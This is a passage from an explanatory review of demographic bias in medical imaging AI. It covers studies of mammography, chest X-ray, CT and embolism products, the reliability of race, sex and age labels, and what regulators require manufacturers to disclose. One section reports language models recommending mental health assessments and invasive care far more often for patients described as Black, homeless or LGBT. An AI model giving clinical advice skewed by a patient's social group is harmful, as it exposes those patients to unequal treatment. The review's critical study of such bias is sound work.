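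Newer equipment can have a similar effect. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography software in the United Kingdom (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). It recalled 10.9% of women for further tests when the images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, and 6.3% when they came from an older model. If clinics in one community bought the newer machines first, women there would get more false alarms.

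Differences like these depend partly on the patients used to choose the threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* examined three mammography systems, all of which performed better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. When the researchers set the thresholds using only the younger women and applied them to the whole population, false positives more than doubled for every system.

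Finally, a network can take a shortcut, relying on something that tends to accompany a disease instead of on signs of the disease. Rafferty and Rajan mention the chest drains and breathing tubes visible in many X-rays from intensive care. A patient's demographic group can also serve as a shortcut. Suppose 30% of the older men in the training data have a disease, but only 5% of the young women. A network that can recognise these patients will make fewer errors if it raises the score of every older man and lowers that of every young woman. More of the young women who have the disease will then score below the threshold.

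Doctors also take age and sex into account, often rightly. The shortcut is most harmful when the pattern holds only in the training data, for example because one hospital happened to treat mostly older men for the disease.

### Race recognition and the early X-ray studies

A network can use race as a shortcut only if it can detect race in an image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that this is possible by training networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms, although radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from such images. The team could not find a simple explanation. Body mass index and breast density, for instance, predicted race poorly. AuntMinnie's *AI for medical imaging must be monitored for bias* describes another study in which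 AI identified patients' demographic characteristics from chest X-rays with high accuracy.

This doesn't show that a network trained to find disease uses race. But a year earlier, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had found a pattern that using race as a shortcut could produce. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms*, they trained networks on large public collections of chest X-rays. The networks more often labelled ill patients as having no finding if they were women, young, Black, Hispanic, or on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

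*AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a later test of a foundation model on 127,118 chest X-rays. A foundation model is a network that has learned general features from many images so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. The model's disease-related features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients, and its performance was uneven across groups.

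Later work suggests that part of the problem comes from how the images are made. Lotter (2024) found that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays affect how AI recognizes race, and that correcting for them reduced the gap in underdiagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks which encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. The researchers could shrink these gaps on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals.

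Bad labels could in principle explain some of the early results, although the label "no finding" is more reliable than most. The radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's check agreed with it 75–85% of the time, compared with 15–40% for lung cancer, but the check covered only 20 images per label in each collection. Even errors in 15–25% of labels could create or hide a gap of a few points if they were more common in one group.

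### Newer tests of research models

Rafferty and Rajan also trained networks on four public collections of chest X-rays and compared results by sex and age in the three that record them. The table gives the AUC of one network, averaged over five abnormalities and the label "no finding". For each row, they trained the network on some of a collection's patients and tested it on others.

| Collection | Women | Men | Under 40 | 40–64 | 65 and over |
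|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (United States) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| ChestX-ray14 (United States) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The AI worked less well for women than for men in all three collections, and best for the middle age group. Rafferty and Rajan attribute these differences to some groups being small in the training data. That fits CheXpert, where only 34% of the patients were women, but not PadChest, where the AI did worse for women and people over 65 than for men and younger people, even though women were 53% of the patients and people over 65 were 63%. Something else must be involved, perhaps that older people more often have several conditions at once.

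Some of the age figures may also be unreliable. After selecting their data, the researchers had only 48 PadChest images of a collapsed lung, and they kept about a tenth of the images for testing. That leaves around five cases to divide among three age groups, even though this condition counts for a sixth of each average. The published table has no confidence intervals.

The errors differ in kind from those in the early studies. In CheXpert, sensitivity was slightly higher for women than for men (78% versus 75%), but specificity was much lower (57% versus 80%). The pattern in PadChest was similar. In these two collections, the main problem was that the network applied labels to women too readily, rather than that it missed disease. In ChestX-ray14, both sensitivity and specificity were lower for women.

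These gaps are small compared with the drop in performance when a network is tested on another hospital's images. The same network had an AUC of 0.94 on PadChest, the collection it was trained on, but 0.65 on CheXpert and 0.58 on a collection from a Boston hospital. The difference in AUC between men and women in PadChest was less than 0.05. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which of the four collections an image came from, and it was almost always right. To avoid harming patients, a hospital therefore needs to know how a product performs on its own scans, as well as how it performs for women and men elsewhere.

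In BenchX, a much larger study, Chen and colleagues assembled 85,355 CT scans from six collections to test 12 models trained on public data. They conclude that "racial disparities are severe and systemic" and that most of the leading models find almost no tumours in Black and Pacific Islander patients.

The evidence for this is extremely thin. The table behind it comes from one collection, in which every model's sensitivity was either 0% or 50% for Black patients and either 0% or 100% for Pacific Islanders. The other published measures confirm that the collection had only two scans with tumours from Black patients and one from a Pacific Islander, so a model that missed both tumours in Black patients had a sensitivity of zero for that group. There were about 11 scans with tumours from Asian patients and 48 from White patients.

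In another BenchX collection, the model that did best overall had a sensitivity of 67% for Asian patients, 55% for Black patients and 43% for White patients. These groups were also small, with about 20 tumours each for Black and White patients and fewer for Asian patients. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about how performance varies by race, even though it has more than 85,000 scans.

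The evidence for differences by age is much stronger. In one collection, which had 96 scans with tumours from people aged 21 to 40, all 12 models missed a larger share of tumours in that group than in people aged 41 to 60. For U-Net, a widely used design, sensitivity rose from 63% at ages 21–40 to 70% at 41–60, 76% at 61–80 and 86% above 80. Chen and colleagues suggest that younger people's smaller organs make tumours harder to distinguish. They also report that several models fail completely in people aged 20 or under, but that group had only two scans with tumours.

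The team then added computer-generated tumours to one model's training data to make up for the shortage of examples in some groups. Sensitivity rose in every group, but it rose more at ages 61–80 (from 54% to 87%) than at ages 21–40 (from 42% to 60%), so the gap between these two groups grew from 12 points to 26. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe the rise in sensitivity as reducing demographic gaps.

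### Mammography products

Brown-Mulry and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of a commercial mammography product. They ran Lunit INSIGHT DBT on 163,449 screening examinations from four Emory Healthcare hospitals in the US state of Georgia. Unusually, the study included almost equal numbers of Black and White women. Lunit helped fund the study, and three of its employees were co-authors.

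| Group | Examinations with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 653 | 71% | 93% | 0.91 |
| White | 619 | 77% | 93% | 0.92 |
| Asian | 61 | 69% | 92% | 0.88 |
| Under 50 | 182 | 71% | 95% | 0.93 |
| 50–74 | 998 | 72% | 93% | 0.91 |
| 75 and over | 188 | 81% | 88% | 0.91 |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues conclude that performance "was robust across demographics". The AUCs support this, but the sensitivities are less reassuring. At Lunit's commercial threshold, the product missed 29% of cancers in Black women and 23% in White women. Based on the rounded percentages, the six-point gap has a margin of error of about five points (p ≈ 0.01). It would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for all the comparisons in the study. Still, this is the comparison most people would have chosen in advance, because the product's training data included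 so few Black women.

A difference in the mix of cancer types could account for the gap. The product's sensitivity is 28 percentage points lower for non-invasive cancers than for invasive ones, so if the non-invasive share of cancers were about 21 percentage points higher in Black women, that alone would produce a six-point difference. The paper doesn't separate the two types in its results by race, so readers can't check this.

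The difference by age is much more certain. The product wrongly flagged 12% of the cancer-free examinations in women aged 75 and over, compared with 5% in women under 50. The older group had more than 14,000 cancer-free examinations, so chance can't explain the difference. Sensitivity was also highest in the older women, which suggests the software gives them higher scores whether or not they have cancer. A higher threshold for them would reduce false alarms but miss more cancers. RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* warns that a model can show different demographic biases at different thresholds, and advises researchers and companies to document the thresholds they use.

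Other mammography studies have looked mainly at false positives. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested a different model on the same Emory image collection. A smaller share of the model's flags were correct for Black patients than for patients overall. Cancer was more common in the Black patients' images, which should have made the share larger. The model's overall sensitivity wasn't noticeably lower for Black patients, so the most likely explanation is that it wrongly flagged a larger share of their cancer-free images.

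*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women who had earlier breast surgery or a biopsy clip, a tiny marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a tissue sample. The published counts make it possible to work out how often the tool gave an elevated score to women without cancer:

| Group | White women | All other women | p-value |
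|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy clip only | 101 of 1,660 (6.1%) | 91 of 926 (9.8%) | below 0.001 |
| Earlier surgery | 129 of 1,996 (6.5%) | 73 of 847 (8.6%) | 0.04 |

These comparisons don't adjust for age, and women with false positives were about four years older on average. The missing adjustment could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whether the White women were older or younger than the other women.

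Differences between groups can disappear once other characteristics are taken into account. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested a research model that sorted regions of mammograms into normal and abnormal. After the researchers adjusted for the features of the images, race and age no longer predicted false positives, but dense breast tissue did. The model mistook abnormal regions for normal ones somewhat more often in White patients than in others, a result at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Adjustment doesn't make a gap harmless, because if Black women have more of the image features that lead to false alarms, they still get more false alarms. But it does give the developer a better idea of what to fix.

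The British test of Google's software is the largest study without clear gaps. Kelly and colleagues used mammograms from 115,973 women and followed the women for 39 months, so the count included cancers that appeared long after the scan. Sensitivity was 54% for the software and 44% for the first human reader. The team compared the two within groups defined by age, ethnicity, breast density and the deprivation of the area where the women lived, and found no notable differences.

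For each group, the researchers checked whether the data could rule out the software's sensitivity being more than five percentage points below the human reader's. The data could not rule this out for women of mixed ethnicity or women from the most deprived tenth of areas. If cancer was as common in these groups as in the whole study, they had only about 20 and 40 cases respectively. In the deprived areas, the software found a larger share of the cancers than the human reader did, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a shortfall of more than five points.

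This design tests whether any group would be worse off if the software replaced one of a screening programme's readers, which the programme has to check before making the change. It doesn't show that the software works equally well for all groups. If the software and the human both missed more cancers in Asian women than in White women, the software could still pass the test for Asian women. Many of the authors, including the lead author, work for Google Research.

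Small studies add little evidence about differences between groups. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by age, race and ethnicity, or breast density, but had only 202 patients. Testing a product in a single population doesn't help either. In *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution*, a product put 840 of 2,390 Mexican women at medium or high risk, while radiologists put 257 at high risk. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether the product works less well for Mexican women or flags too many women everywhere.

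Sometimes the data needed to compare groups are missing. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* used complete records from two British screening sites, but ethnicity was available for fewer than 30% of the women, too few for a comparison.

### Chest scans and X-rays

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) tested a product from the company Aidoc that looks for these clots on CT scans. The product was already running at the 17 sites of Emory's health system. In its summary for the FDA, Aidoc had reported a sensitivity of 94.9%, based on 499 cases, but had given no information about the patients' demographics.

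The Emory team used 30,678 scans, of which 3,279 showed a clot. Overall sensitivity was 86.8%.

| Group | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 86.5–90.4% |
| Black | 85.9% | 84.4–87.5% |
| Hispanic | 83.6% | 76.3–89.3% |
| Asian | 85.2% | 74.6–93.8% |
| Women | 87.1% | 85.5–88.7% |
| Men | 86.4% | 84.6–88.3% |

Mansuri and colleagues describe performance as "broadly equitable" but say that they need more patients to be sure about the smaller groups. Judging by the width of the intervals, only about 125 Hispanic patients and 50 Asian patients had a clot. The groups of Black and White patients were much larger, and the 2.6-point gap between them (margin of error about 2.5 points, p ≈ 0.04) is weak evidence of a small difference.

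Where a clot is and how recent it is affect detection far more than the patient's race does. The product found 99% of the largest clots, which straddle the main artery, but 73% of those in the smallest branches. It found 90% of recent clots but 65% of older ones. The team's regression included clot features but not race, so it can't show whether Black patients had more of the clots that the product tends to miss.

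The study could have missed differences in the product's accuracy between groups. It judged the product against radiologists' reports, but the radiologists could see the product's flag when they wrote them. If both missed a clot, the study counted the patient as healthy. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the original scans because the image quality was poor or the report was uncertain. If one group had more of these scans, the study would not detect any extra errors the product made on them.

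For chest X-ray products, the best evidence on differences by age and sex comes from the tuberculosis studies described earlier. All five products that Qin and colleagues tested did worse in people over 60. Products did better in women in some studies and in men in others.

The evidence on race is narrower than one would expect from the number of studies. Three of the mammography studies and the embolism study used patients from Emory, and several researchers worked on both the Lunit and embolism studies. Emory's large number of Black patients makes it well suited to detecting gaps. But its scanners and referral habits could create or hide differences between groups, so the results may not match those at other hospitals.

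### Chatbots and scraped text

The worry about scraped content raised in Osaka Metropolitan University's press release applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The networks discussed above are trained on labeled medical images. Human bias can also affect them, through the radiologists' reports that supply many of the labels and through decisions about who gets a scan, but their training data has no text about social groups from which they could learn stereotypes.

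Bias in medical language models is easier to test for because a researcher can change a patient's race in a written case and leave everything else the same, which is impossible with an X-ray. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, and wrote each in 32 versions. One version gave no social information, and each of the others assigned the patient to a different group. Nine language models then produced more than 1.7 million answers about what to do next.

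The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was described as Black, homeless, or lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender. For some of these groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

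Because the medical details were identical, the social description must have caused these differences. This is stronger evidence of bias than any of the imaging studies offers. However, nobody was treated based on the answers, so the study can't show how much harm would follow. The nine models are also old now, and current ones may respond differently.

Some newer models both read scans and write text, so the two kinds of system are becoming harder to separate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. They built it on a general-purpose model that handles both images and text, so it could have acquired bias from either. They compared its reports across groups defined by gender, age and race and saw no noticeable drop in quality for any group.

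That result is reassuring, but the test mostly measured how closely each draft matched a radiologist's report. If radiologists miss a disease more often in one group, a model that misses the same cases still gets a good score.

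## Sex, age, race and ethnicity as categories in medical data

Every comparison between groups relies on labels in patients' records, and these labels are often vaguer than they look in a results table. Hospitals usually record sex and age. Race and ethnicity are missing more often, and their meanings vary between countries and sometimes between visits to the same hospital.

| Label | What it describes | Typical entries |
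|---|---|---|
| Sex | Anatomy, physiology, hormones and genes | Female, male, intersex |
| Gender | Identity and how a person expresses it | Woman, man, transgender, non-binary |
| Race | A social category for sorting people | Black, White, Asian |
| Ethnicity | Shared language, religion, beliefs and customs | Hispanic, non-Hispanic |
| Ancestry | Where a person's forebears lived, sometimes estimated from DNA | West African, Finnish |

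The definitions of sex, gender, race and ethnicity come from Ong and colleagues' audit of eye papers. Of the five terms, ancestry is the closest to genetics, but it doesn't divide people into races. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes genetic variation between populations as continuous and overlapping. Many researchers switched from "race" to "ethnicity" because the word sounded more acceptable, but the committee found that ethnicity has similar shortcomings and that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

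The official categories also change. In 2024 the US government added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its list, as the National Academies describe. The earlier standard classified Lebanese and Egyptian patients as White, so the share of a hospital's patients recorded as White can now fall even if the patients are the same.

### Who fills in the form

In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined six public collections of heart ultrasound scans. The documentation for one calls its sex field "genotypical sex" but mentions no genetic testing. In another, the field holds the sex assigned at birth where the hospital has it, which may or may not come from the patients themselves. For a third, the team couldn't tell whether the field meant sex or gender.

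For most patients this makes little difference, because their sex and gender match, but transgender and intersex patients can't be identified in the data. Sex is usually the more useful label in radiology because scans show the body, but even an accurate entry doesn't show whether a patient has had hormone treatment, which can change breast tissue. Researchers seldom explain how they determined a patient's sex or gender. Ong and colleagues found an explanation in 12 of the 44 NIH-funded eye papers that reported sex and in none of the 14 that reported gender.

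Race is harder to record consistently because a patient and a receptionist can disagree about it. Staff at one Boston hospital record race at each admission, and Feeney and colleagues found that some patients had conflicting entries. Either staff had guessed or patients had given different answers on different days. For these patients, Feeney and colleagues used the label that appeared most often.

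Whether it is better to use the race a patient reports or the race a doctor perceives depends on the purpose. If the worry is that doctors treat some patients worse, the race the doctor perceives may matter more. A paper should at least state which it used.

### How age bands hide or create a gap

Age is the most reliable of these labels, but researchers have to decide where to divide it. *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records* gives a model's sensitivity in four age bands:

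| Age | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 40–71 | 39% |
| 71–79 | 43% |
| 79–86 | 41% |
| Over 86 | 24% |

The model does much worse in the oldest patients. If the researchers had used only two age bands, divided at 79, sensitivity would have been about 41% in the younger band and 33% in the older one, assuming equal numbers of heart failure cases in each original band. The gap would have shrunk from about 17 points to about eight. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), which uses Stanford hospital records, has a single band for ages 65 to 89, and bands like that would hide most of the drop.

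The choice of age bands can also create a gap in sensitivity between groups. Suppose 40 patients have a disease: 12 are under 60, eight are 60–64, eight are 65–69 and 12 are 70 or over. The software misses two patients aged 60–64 and two aged 65–69. With a cut at 65, sensitivity is 90% in both groups. With a cut at 60, it is 100% for younger patients and 86% for older ones. With a cut at 70, it is 86% for younger patients and 100% for older ones. A researcher who tries all three cuts can report whichever result looks best or most alarming.

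Choosing the bands before seeing the results prevents this. Researchers can also plot sensitivity against age without using bands, if they have enough patients.

### American categories in other countries

Under American racial categories, almost everyone in the Ugandan tuberculosis study would be Black, and almost everyone at a hospital in Osaka would be Asian, so a table of results by race would have only one useful row in either place. A Ugandan clinic would probably learn more from results by HIV status, since HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on X-ray. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports a similar warning from an international team of researchers that ideas of race and ethnicity don't necessarily carry over from one society to another.

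This makes the Osaka review's figure for race harder to interpret. Walston and colleagues counted all 545 studies as able to report race or ethnicity, but some may have had only one group to report.

Such studies can still help if they describe their patients plainly. But a difference in results between a Japanese study and an American one isn't necessarily a difference between Asian and White patients, because the hospitals also have different scanners and referral habits.

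A test set with a few patients from a group can be more misleading than one with none. In one of the heart ultrasound collections, 85% of patients were White. Feeney and colleagues tested a model on three sets of scans from this collection, each with four or five scans from Black patients. The model's accuracy for Black patients, averaged over three stages of disease, was 33%, 83% and 67% on the three sets. The confidence interval ran from 0% to 100%.

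### What a broad label conceals

Suppose software finds a disease in 45 of 50 Chinese patients who have it (90%) and 15 of 25 Indian patients who have it (60%). A paper that groups them as "Asian" will report a sensitivity of 80% (60 of 75). If sensitivity for White patients is also 80%, the paper will show no gap between Asian and White patients.

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that this happens. The team analyzed 418,000 emergency department visits at the Boston hospital mentioned above, where patients could choose a broad label such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian – Chinese". The team tested five risk scores on 26 narrow groups within four broad ones. The scores predicted whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within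 three days.

For each outcome and each of four measures of performance, the researchers compared the spread of results across the four broad groups with the average spread within them. The spread within groups was larger in 9 of 12 comparisons, sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups give noisier results, which could inflate the spread within groups, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the broad groups cut down to a similar size and found the same pattern.

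Some of these differences don't mean that the scores were faulty. The hospital's coding placed patients who identified as Brazilian under White. They were admitted less often than White patients overall, and the score missed a larger share of those admitted. Movva and colleagues say the score underestimated Brazilian patients' risk. But even a score that estimates every patient's risk correctly can miss a larger share of cases in a lower-risk group, because more of that group's cases fall below a fixed threshold.

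The size of a group mostly didn't predict how well the scores worked for it, which counts against the idea that a shortage of training examples explains every gap. The study covers one hospital and scores based mainly on vital signs and medical history, so it can't show how much variation broad labels hide in studies of scans. It does suggest that a good result for "Asian" patients as a whole may hide worse results for some groups within that label.

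Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of problem in a larger Californian study, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, which tested formulas that predict cardiovascular disease without using race. The calibration slope compares predicted with actual disease. A slope of 1 is ideal, and the team took a lower one to mean that the formula predicted too much disease.

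| Group | Patients | Average age | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Asian patients | 81,424 | 48 | 0.84 |
| Indian | 25,182 | 43 | 0.99 |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 50 | 0.73 |
| Filipino | 11,539 | 51 | 0.77 |
| Japanese | 4,174 | 56 | 0.85 |

The predictions were about right for Indian patients but clearly too high for Chinese patients, so the figure for all Asian patients describes neither group. Yan and colleagues conclude that the formulas predicted accurately across diverse Asian populations, which seems too favorable given the result for Chinese patients.

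"Other" is an even worse category. In the Californian study, it combined Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people of several races, so nobody can act on a result for it. Feeney and colleagues checked the hospital records for one "Other" group and found that most of its patients were Asian or had no recorded race.

### Patients in two small groups

Separate tables for sex and race can hide a problem that affects only people in a particular combination of groups. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of patients with a disease whom the software found:

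| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| White | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 30 of 40 |

Sensitivity is 75% for women, men, Black patients and White patients, but the software misses half the Black women and half the White men.

Few studies are large enough to detect this. If 10% of patients had the disease, and the shares of women and Black patients were typical of the Osaka review, the median study among the review's 77 would include about five Black women with the disease.

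The number of multiracial people in the United States is growing, but researchers have no standard way to count them, as Columbia Public Health notes in its account of the National Academies report. Many hospital systems accept only one answer for race, so these patients have to pick one group or end up in "Other".

### Missing labels

Race may be missing from a medical record because the hospital never asked or because the patient declined to answer. The Californian study put both kinds of patients in one "unknown" group of 22,386 people, 6% of the total.

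Patients whose race is unknown can differ considerably from other patients. In the Stanford records, they had a higher death rate. In the Californian study, they had less cardiovascular disease than average (2.7% against 6.3%), although they were also younger and the researchers followed them for less time. Excluding these patients can therefore bias a comparison, and the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

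Suppose software detects a disease in 45 of 50 Black patients who have it, or 90%. It also detects the disease in 10 of 20 patients who have it but whose race nobody recorded. If all 20 are Black, the true figure is 55 of 70, or 79%. A paper that excludes those 20 will report 90% and give readers no reason to doubt it.

Privacy law accounts for some of the gaps. European Union data protection law puts racial or ethnic origin in a special class of data, which organisations may use only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards. Sex and age are not in that class. American rules limit detail about age, because the usual method for removing identifiers from health records puts everyone aged 90 or over into a single group.

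Publishing results for very small groups can also make patients identifiable. One of the CT collections in BenchX had only one tumour scan from a Pacific Islander, and someone who knew the hospital might be able to work out whose it was. JPHMP Direct's *New Guidance for Reporting Race and Ethnicity in Research and Practice Articles* advises that authors needn't give specific figures when these could identify participants.

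Walston and colleagues argue that because patients have a right to privacy, recommending more rigorous data collection is "as impractical as it is unhelpful". They prefer that researchers label unknown values clearly and test the product on a second, well-labelled dataset. Both are good suggestions, but they are too pessimistic about collection. In one heart ultrasound dataset from two Californian hospitals, race was missing for 19–23% of patients at Stanford and at most 1.5% at Cedars-Sinai. Some hospitals could evidently collect this information much more completely, unless staff at Cedars-Sinai were filling in missing values themselves.

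### Substitutes and their errors

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI in clinical use. When a study didn't report race, they inferred it from the patients' country by matching the World Health Organization's regions to American racial categories.

Assigning race by study location works tolerably for China, which supplied more of the studies than any other country, but badly for mixed populations. A Black patient in a London study would presumably be counted as White, and no single race fits the Americas, a region that includes the United States and Brazil. The team report that 49.1% of patients were White and 42.6% Asian, but those figures partly reflect where the studies took place.

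The study's main result on race was that AI was more accurate than doctors for White and Asian patients (82.0% against 78.1%) but about as accurate for Black and multiracial patients (79.7% against 79.2%). If the race labels were based on country, this may be a comparison between health systems.

American researchers also estimate race from names and census data. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on unreliable group labels, cites work of this kind. A Filipino patient with a Spanish surname can easily be put in the wrong group. Random labeling errors make a gap between groups look smaller. If sensitivity is 90% in one group and 70% in another of the same size, and a fifth of the labels in each are wrong, the measured figures are 86% and 74%. Errors that are more common among sicker patients could shrink the gap further or widen it.

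Networks can predict race from X-rays, but using their predictions to fill in missing labels could be misleading. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a method for finding differences between sets of images, compares X-rays that a network confidently classed as White or Asian and concludes that such predictions rest largely on non-biological confounders. If the predicted label partly reflects how or why the hospital took the image, those factors may explain a gap between the predicted groups instead of race.

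Another approach searches, without using labels, for any cluster of images on which a model does badly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used this approach and found groups with accuracy below 60%, although most groups were near 90%. The recorded patient data had revealed no such failures. The clusters didn't correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. The method is good for finding faults, but a hospital can't use it to check whether a product works as well for women as for men.

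### What to disclose when labels are incomplete

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine items that an audit should publish. Several concern the choice between methods for correcting a model, which doesn't arise when testing a finished product. The rest adapt well to a validation study. The table lists them along with the source of the labels, which is just as important because of the problems described above. The examples are invented.

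| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the label came from | Patients chose it at registration |
| How many labels are missing | Race unknown for 60 of 1,000 patients, including 9 of the 100 with the disease |
| Whose labels are missing | Mostly patients who arrived by ambulance |
| Results for combined groups | Found 4 of 5 Black women with the disease |
| The group with the worst result, and how stable that is | Black men, but Asian women in a second test set |

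The last item matters because chance often determines which group is worst off. Tomar tested models on American census data, with tasks such as predicting income. Rerunning the process with a different random seed and sample changed the worst-off combination of race and sex 58% of the time. Applying a common method for equalising error rates changed it in 73% of the cases where the method had made some combined group worse off. Only the 15-point difference between these figures is evidence that the method itself had an effect.

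Tomar also found that hiding labels changed the recommended method less often than a full rerun did (37% against 54%). The experiment hid labels from the correction methods but used all of them to measure the results, which a hospital with incomplete records can't do. The finding therefore doesn't show that missing labels are harmless.

### Whether race belongs in these reports

Few people object to reporting results by sex or age. Reporting by race is more controversial, because critics see race as a crude social label that readers easily mistake for a biological one. The National Academies state that race and ethnicity "should never be construed as biological constructs" or used as a causal explanation for an individual's health.

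A table that shows lower sensitivity for Black patients could lead readers to look for a biological difference that doesn't exist. In the embolism study by Mansuri and colleagues, for example, a racial gap could simply reflect the kinds of clot each group had. The team whose advice Physics World reports worries that mistaken findings of this kind could lead to bad health policy and worsen existing inequities.

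Supporters reply that without the label, nobody can detect unequal treatment. Ong and colleagues cite a study by Obermeyer and others of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm ranked patients by their expected cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could find the problem only because they knew the patients' race.

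The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The National Academies also say that recording race will remain necessary for examining health inequities and for legal reasons. They object to treating race as an explanation, and results can be presented by race in a table without doing that.

Much of the fiercest argument is about whether a model should use race to make its predictions. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that removing race would harm patients of all races, because doctors make better decisions with more information. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2023), in *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities*, point out that hospitals record some facts, such as a family history of cancer, less reliably for Black patients, and that a model that uses race may be able to allow for this. HealthDay's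 *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) describes a study in which the benefit of using race was smaller than expected, partly because most people would get the same decision either way.

Someone can oppose using race as an input and still want results reported by race. The formulas that Yan and colleagues tested don't use race, but checking them by race showed that they predicted too little disease in Black and White patients and too much in Asian patients. HealthITAnalytics reports that a "race-neutral" model missed a larger share of cases among racial and ethnic minorities than among White patients.

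Where they can, researchers should measure the factors that race stands in for, such as income, the type of scanner or the stage of disease, because those results suggest what to fix. These measurements can't fully replace race, because nobody has a complete list of the factors and a neural network can detect signs of race that radiologists can't see. The case for reporting race is strong in a country where it has affected how people are treated, provided researchers explain where the labels came from and don't present race as the cause of a gap. The case is weaker in some other countries, and a hospital in Osaka would gain almost nothing from the same table.

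## What regulators, journals and reporting guidelines ask for

In December 2026, no device rule in force in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Japan expressly required a manufacturer to publish a radiology product's accuracy by sex, age or race. Regulators ask manufacturers to share some of this information with them privately, but often make the request in non-binding documents. Medical journals ask researchers to publish it, but they print many papers that leave it out.

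### What American law requires of manufacturers

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with a device already on sale. The company gives the FDA its test results. It must also either write a public summary or promise to send its safety and effectiveness data to anyone who asks. If the company relied on clinical tests, federal regulations require the summary to describe the people tested, "where applicable", but the regulations don't mention sex, age or race.

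Even this duty often doesn't apply. Companies usually test radiology software on stored scans, and a summary may describe this as laboratory testing rather than a clinical study. This may be why Windecker and colleagues found no clinical study for so many devices.

The FDA also has binding rules, known as special controls, for particular types of device. For several types of software that flag or mark suspicious findings on scans, the company must test enough cases from important groups to measure performance in each, and it must give users a summary of the results. But the rules' examples of these groups are based on features of the lesion or organ, the stage of the disease and the imaging equipment. An FDA reviewer can also ask for results by age or sex after deciding that they matter for a particular product.

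If a company submits too little, the FDA can request more or refuse clearance. It has evidently not used this power to make companies publish demographic data, since auditors keep finding cleared devices whose summaries contain none.

### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, goes further. It includes an example model card (a short, standard description of an AI model, its data and its performance) and an example public 510(k) summary that contains one. In the full text, reprinted by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups, such as those defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. If manufacturers followed the draft, hospitals and the public would learn much more than they do now.

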